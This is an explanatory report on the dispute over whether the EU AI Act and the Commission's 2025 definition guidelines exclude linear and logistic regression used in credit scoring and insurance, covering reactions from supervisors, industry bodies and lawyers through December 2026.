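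The Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax because it needs no prior learning from data. Expert systems do not need it either, but the Commission counts them as AI. Paragraph 39 also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI, and minimax is a search method. A chess program also reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down, which would be a sensible reason for including expert systems. The Data Protection Report found it unclear why the absence of data-driven learning should decide the matter for heuristics and not for other rule-based software.

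The guidelines treat expert systems inconsistently. In paragraph 55, when describing predictions, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The word "certain" avoids a direct contradiction with paragraph 39, but the Commission does not explain how to tell these systems from the medical expert systems it calls AI.

### How much weight the exclusions carry

The Commission cautioned that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, that each system needs its own assessment, and that no automatic determination or exhaustive list is possible. These caveats fit poorly with paragraph 49, whose exclusion begins "All machine-based systems" and carries no qualification. They also mean that a lender cannot settle whether a score counts as an AI system just by saying that it uses logistic regression, because it has to look at how it built that score.

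The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national authority or court could therefore read paragraph 42 as excluding regression and still decline to follow it because it conflicts with Recital 12. The Commission may also change the text. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised updates based on practical experience and new questions. These caveats partly address ICCL's worry, but they also make the exclusion less useful to banks, which wanted certainty.

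The Commission points out that most AI systems face no requirements. A shop that uses regression to forecast sales would have almost no obligations even if its forecast counted as an AI system. An exclusion for regression therefore does little for harmless uses and mostly benefits those that lawmakers singled out as high-risk, including credit scoring.

### Reactions from finance and the legal profession

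On publication day, Bertuzzi reported the exclusion banks had asked for and did not qualify it. German banks and insurers still described it as explicit in 2026. The Data Protection Report expected the exclusion to be "hugely impactful" if it survived in the final version, because life and health insurers, like consumer lenders, use regression for high-risk decisions. It doubted the exclusion would cover regression combined with more advanced techniques, such as an image classifier that also uses reinforcement learning.

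Other lawyers were more cautious. The law firm Gide, in *Publication of two sets of guidelines in connection with the AI Act*, described the passage on regression as a response to the financial industry, especially insurers, but reported that some stakeholders questioned its exact scope. Linklaters thought the guidelines gave "some assurance" that many traditional systems would fall outside the Act. Reed Smith complained that they lacked the practical "grip" organisations need to assess their own software with legal certainty. The trade publication Citeline, writing for medical technology companies in *EU Clarifies AI System Definition, Including Specific Medical Technologies*, called the text helpful but noted that grey areas persisted.

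*How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, objected to drawing the line by technique. It observed that a single neuron in a neural network only multiplies, adds and normalises, much as a regression does. The comparison holds for the invented credit score. The blog concluded that the guidelines had made matters "less clear, not more", but it overstated the confusion in one respect by listing rule-based expert systems among the exclusions when the Commission includes them.

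Outside the legal profession, Friso Spinhoven of the Dutch IT company Conclusion warned in *A closer look at the EU AI Act* (2025) that providers might escape their duties by claiming that a model is too simple to be AI. This concern is close to that of the digital-rights groups. The groups' joint statement predates the guidelines and so does not assess them. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch do not appear to have published an analysis of the final wording comparable to ICCL's in the months after the guidelines came out.

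Law firms' advice reflected the uncertainty. In *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, Freshfields told companies to document in detail why they consider a system to be outside the definition. The Data Protection Report recommended that a company first check whether a tool serves a high-risk purpose, and only then whether it might fall outside the definition. A consumer lender can complete the first check immediately, so the outcome depends on the second. Even Leaseurope, which claimed some of the credit for the Commission's change of position, wrote in October 2025 that the status of long-established statistical models "can be still open to interpretation".

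## How the exclusion came back into dispute, July 2025 to December 2026

The European Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, nearly six months after publishing them. The exclusions in paragraphs 40 to 51 match the February text (European Commission, 2025) word for word, including a grammatical slip in paragraph 49. ICCL's objections therefore apply equally to the adopted version.

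### How the EU's insurance supervisor used paragraph 42

Eight days later, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, relied on the adopted guidelines in its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). The Opinion advises national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. EIOPA used the Act's definition together with the guidelines to determine which systems the advice covers, and it quoted paragraph 42 in a footnote. It did not say whether it read the paragraph as excluding regression itself or only tools that speed regression up.

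The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), which represents the professionals who calculate insurance risks, assumed that the paragraph excludes linear and logistic regression. EIOPA was more cautious, writing that the AI Office might clarify the definition later and that insurers must govern their mathematical models properly whether or not they count as AI.

### The definition applied to a medical questionnaire

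The most detailed attempt to apply the guidelines to a real regression concerns SPIDeRR, a medical tool not yet in use that estimates the probability that a person with joint or muscle complaints has a rheumatic disease. The person answers an online questionnaire about symptoms such as morning stiffness, basic personal details and earlier diagnoses. Researchers chose the factors for their clinical relevance, a computer fitted a weight to each one, and the weights then stay fixed. The tool has the same structure as the invented lender's credit score.

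Villalobos-Quesada, whose work is part of the SPIDeRR project, turned the seven elements of the definition into yes-or-no questions, each with a request for reasons. The questions on autonomy and inference come in two versions, one about building the system and one about using it.

SPIDeRR clearly met four elements: it is machine-based, has objectives, produces outputs and can influence its environment. It is not adaptive. The answers on autonomy and inference differed between development and use. During development, the computer estimated the weights without a person doing the calculations, and so derived a model from data. In use, the system runs only when someone submits a questionnaire, and it does arithmetic that a person could do by hand.

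Villalobos-Quesada could not conclude whether SPIDeRR is an AI system. One could give more weight to the finished system, since the Act regulates products that people sell or use. But the Commission wrote that an element of the definition may be present in only one phase of a system's lifecycle. SPIDeRR also matched none of the Commission's examples of excluded software.

The guidelines support a firmer answer than this. A system can be autonomous even if people type in its inputs, and Villalobos-Quesada found inference in the building phase, where the Commission looks for it. SPIDeRR therefore meets every required element, and only the broad reading of paragraph 42, which Villalobos-Quesada considers unlikely, would exclude it from the Act. The remaining concern is that, if fitting a few weights is enough, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary statistics, even though Recital 12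 aims to keep simpler software out.

### Financial supervisors ask for an exception

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The proposal gave the financial sector a chance to have the Act itself changed. In an opinion on the proposal issued on 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's large banks, asked for generalised linear models to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring. These models, which include logistic regression, add up weighted factors and use a fixed function to turn the total into a prediction.

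The central bank argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how such a model works, so it is not the kind of "black box" that the high-risk duties address. It limited the request to standalone models. It suggested the Act's list of high-risk uses and the guidelines on the definition as possible places for the change, citing paragraph 42 of the guidelines. The need for a request suggests that paragraph 42 had not already settled the matter.

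EIOPA's *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), dated 13 April, made a similar request for life and health insurance. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), EIOPA argued that insurers have used generalised linear models since the 1980s and that the models are not autonomous. It also wanted to exempt generalised additive models, which replace some of the fixed weights with curves fitted to data. In the invented credit score, such a curve could make the risk rise slowly up to a debt ratio of 0.4 and steeply after that.

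*EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (2026), by the Italian lawyers Faccendini, Tenaglia and colleagues, reproduces the amendment, which would exempt "AI systems relying solely on generalised linear models" or additive ones, under human supervision. This wording treats the models as AI systems that need an exception. Two days after the date of the letter, the Actuarial Association of Europe backed EIOPA in *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application of the AI* (2026), but maintained that the models already fall outside the definition. The two positions are compatible if the exception is only meant to provide certainty, but EIOPA evidently did not want insurers to rely on paragraph 42 alone.

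### The German banks' and insurers' paper

On 23 April the German Banking Industry Committee, the joint body of five national banking associations, addressed the definition itself on behalf of about 2,500 financial and insurance companies. In *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), it welcomed the guidelines for having "explicitly clarified" that linear and logistic regression are not AI. It was concerned that this might change, citing "indications" that the AI Office "may be reconsidering" its interpretation and might extend the definition to common statistical methods. It also cited "interpretative difficulties of some national supervisory authorities".

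The German Banking Industry Committee named no official, document or authority for either claim, and no official source is known to have confirmed that the AI Office was reconsidering. The report is plausible, since the Commission had reportedly told national governments in December 2024 that it considered these techniques AI. EIOPA's remark about later clarifications also suggests that the subject was still open, but it does not show which way the AI Office was leaning. According to Germany's actuaries, the country's financial supervisor, BaFin, wants a narrower and more pragmatic definition, so not all supervisors with doubts want broader coverage.

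The committee proposed a test that applies to the whole system instead of the statistical method. A standalone regression whose decisions are fully traceable and reproducible would fall outside the definition. A system could be AI if "adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms" materially influence how it reaches decisions. Components that only support or prepare a decision would not count.

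The invented lender's three-weight formula is excluded if an analyst fits it once and leaves it alone. But if a neural network reads applicants' bank statements, scores the stability of their spending, and feeds that score into the formula as a third factor, the whole system may be AI. The final step is still a logistic regression, but the network now influences the decision. This is sensible because it prevents a bank from escaping the Act by putting a regression at the end of a complicated system.

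Other cases are harder to classify. The committee associates AI with models that banks "regularly" retrain, but it does not define "regularly", and a bank may also refit an ordinary scorecard every year or two. Poretschkin's automated scorecard has features of both AI and an ordinary scorecard. An algorithm selected its factors, which suggests AI, but anyone can trace a decision through the finished table of points.

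The larger problem is that the committee's own test does not justify excluding the formula. The committee treats data-driven mechanisms as a mark of AI, and the data on past borrowers determine the weights −3, 4 and 0.8. It replies that decisions take place "within a framework defined by human modelling", but people choose only the factors and the shape of the formula, not the weights. Its closing request covers methods without "any form of machine learning", but the Commission calls fitting a formula to examples with known outcomes supervised learning.

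The committee's other criteria, traceability and reproducibility, also do not come from Article 3(1), and Villalobos-Quesada notes that explainability is not part of the definition either. The committee cites a series of studies to show that logistic regression is easy to interpret, but this argument has the same weakness as AFME's earlier point about transparency. The committee also lists "classical expert systems" in health insurance as software that is not AI. Some of these may only execute written rules, but the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI. The committee's best legal support is still the disputed sentence in paragraph 42.

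### Double regulation and cost

The committee's policy arguments are better than its legal ones. Banks already subject their models to independent validation, back-testing (checking earlier predictions against what happened), change controls and audit trails. The committee argues that the Act would duplicate these controls without reducing risk much.

The European Central Bank describes an overlap between banking supervision and enforcement of the AI Act. Banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and the Act does not treat those models as high-risk. But EU banking law also requires internal models to play an essential role in approving credit, which ties them closely to credit scores. A banking supervisor and the authority enforcing the Act might therefore ask for conflicting changes to a model, probably at different times. The central bank thinks better exchange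 of information would help but not completely resolve the conflict.

The best reply to the committee is in the same opinion, where the central bank writes that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review the Act's requirements or pursue breaches of them, because they have a different mandate. Their main concern is whether a bank is safe and sound. A score that predicts defaults accurately can satisfy a supervisor worried about losses and still treat some group of applicants unfairly. The Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights addresses that unfairness. The Act and banking supervision therefore overlap on documentation and validation, but much less on the rights of applicants.

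The committee warns of damage to competitiveness and of compliance staff spending time on "low-risk standard methods". It gives no figures for these costs, which would fall mainly on the listed high-risk uses, such as consumer credit and life and health insurance.

The committee also says that companies planned their investments around the February 2025 guidelines. A late reversal would be unfair to firms that relied on them in good faith, although the Commission said from the start that the guidelines were non-binding and that it might update them.

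### The German actuaries' version

The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), dated 8 June, makes the same request with more candour about the law. The association wrote that the Commission mentions regression among methods that "may" fall outside the definition, that "considerable scope for interpretation" remains, and that the guidelines leave "a grey area". It then went through the definition element by element, as Villalobos-Quesada did for SPIDeRR. Both found the same four elements present. They differ on two of the other three:

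| Element | Villalobos-Quesada on SPIDeRR | German Association of Actuaries on insurance models | Commission's general position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Present during development, not in use | Absent, because experts specify and maintain the equation | Present if the system produces an output that no person exactly specified |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Inference | Present during development, very limited or absent in use | Absent, because the equation fixes the possible results | The building phase counts |

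The German Association of Actuaries looks almost entirely at the finished model when it addresses inference. It says that experts fully specify the equation, including its parameters, but elsewhere it describes each update as a new "statistical estimation" from data that people have selected. People also approve the result, but a computer derives the weights during the estimation.

Its worked example is a car insurance model in which the expected number of claims is e raised to a weighted sum of the driver's age, annual mileage, region and type of car. With an illustrative weight of −0.025 for age, a 20-year-old has e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the expected claims of a 40-year-old with the same mileage, region and car. Anyone can check this from the published weight, whereas a neural network trained on the same data gives an irregular surface that is hard to explain. The example shows why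 actuaries like these models, but not that the model infers nothing. Car insurance is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The association's request is also broader than the banks', because it would exclude clustering and principal component analysis, two methods for finding structure in data. The guidelines list clustering and dimensionality reduction, which includes principal component analysis, as techniques of unsupervised machine learning. The association is therefore asking the Commission to reverse its guidelines on these methods rather than clarify them.

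One of its policy arguments is new, namely that an insurer has less reason to choose a transparent model if it carries the same duties as an opaque one, so customers may get decisions that are harder to explain. This effect is possible but probably limited, because an insurer can document and oversee a simple model more cheaply than a neural network.

### The draft on high-risk systems and the amending law

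The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, less than four weeks after the German banks' paper. The draft does not change the definition of an AI system. In the part on general principles, the Commission quotes Article 3(1), says that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" meets it, and refers readers to the guidelines of July 2025. It gives no hint of a revision. This is some evidence against an imminent change of position, though the Commission could have included the same cross-reference while officials were still discussing the matter.

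A credit-scoring system is high-risk only if it qualifies as an AI system and has a high-risk use, and the draft clarifies only the second condition. The law firm William Fry notes that scoring a consumer is a high-risk use, whatever other functions the system has. But even an example that closely resembles the invented lender's score cannot show that a plain regression is an AI system. In its reply to the consultation, summarised in *Consultation Summary EC Guidelines on Classifying High Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked the Commission to confirm that the definition excludes generalised linear and additive models, mortality tables and Cox models (which estimate how factors affect the time until an event such as death).

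Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law that grew out of the Digital Omnibus, left Article 3(1) unchanged. Lawmakers reached their provisional agreement on 7 May, after the central bank and EIOPA had made their requests. They endorsed neither reading of paragraph 42, so the financial sector still has to rely on non-binding guidelines. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, calls the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty".

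The law did delay the high-risk duties. For listed uses such as credit scoring, it moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it moved them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the July 2025 text still appears to be the current version of the guidelines. There is no sign that the Commission has published a revision, or that the AI Office has said whether it reconsidered the exclusion.

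On 10 July, EIOPA sent the Commission its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), the latest known step by an official body. The letter concerns the high-risk classification, not the definition of an AI system. In its May draft, the Commission notes that it can amend or remove high-risk uses without a new law if certain conditions are met. It is unclear whether this power allows the Commission to exempt one technique within a use. If it does, a bank's regression could count as an AI system and still be exempt from the high-risk duties, which would give lenders most of what they want without a strained reading of the definition.

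No court or supervisor is known to have decided whether a regression is an AI system, either. Lenders have had little reason to bring a case, because the duties they want to avoid do not apply until December 2027.

Digital-rights groups have been much less visible than the financial sector in this phase. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch are not known to have published any new statement on the definition since mid-2025. Villalobos-Quesada does cite a Dutch NGO that advises organisations to "err on the side of caution" when deciding whether the Act covers a system. A lender that followed this advice would prepare its credit scoring to meet the Act's high-risk duties.
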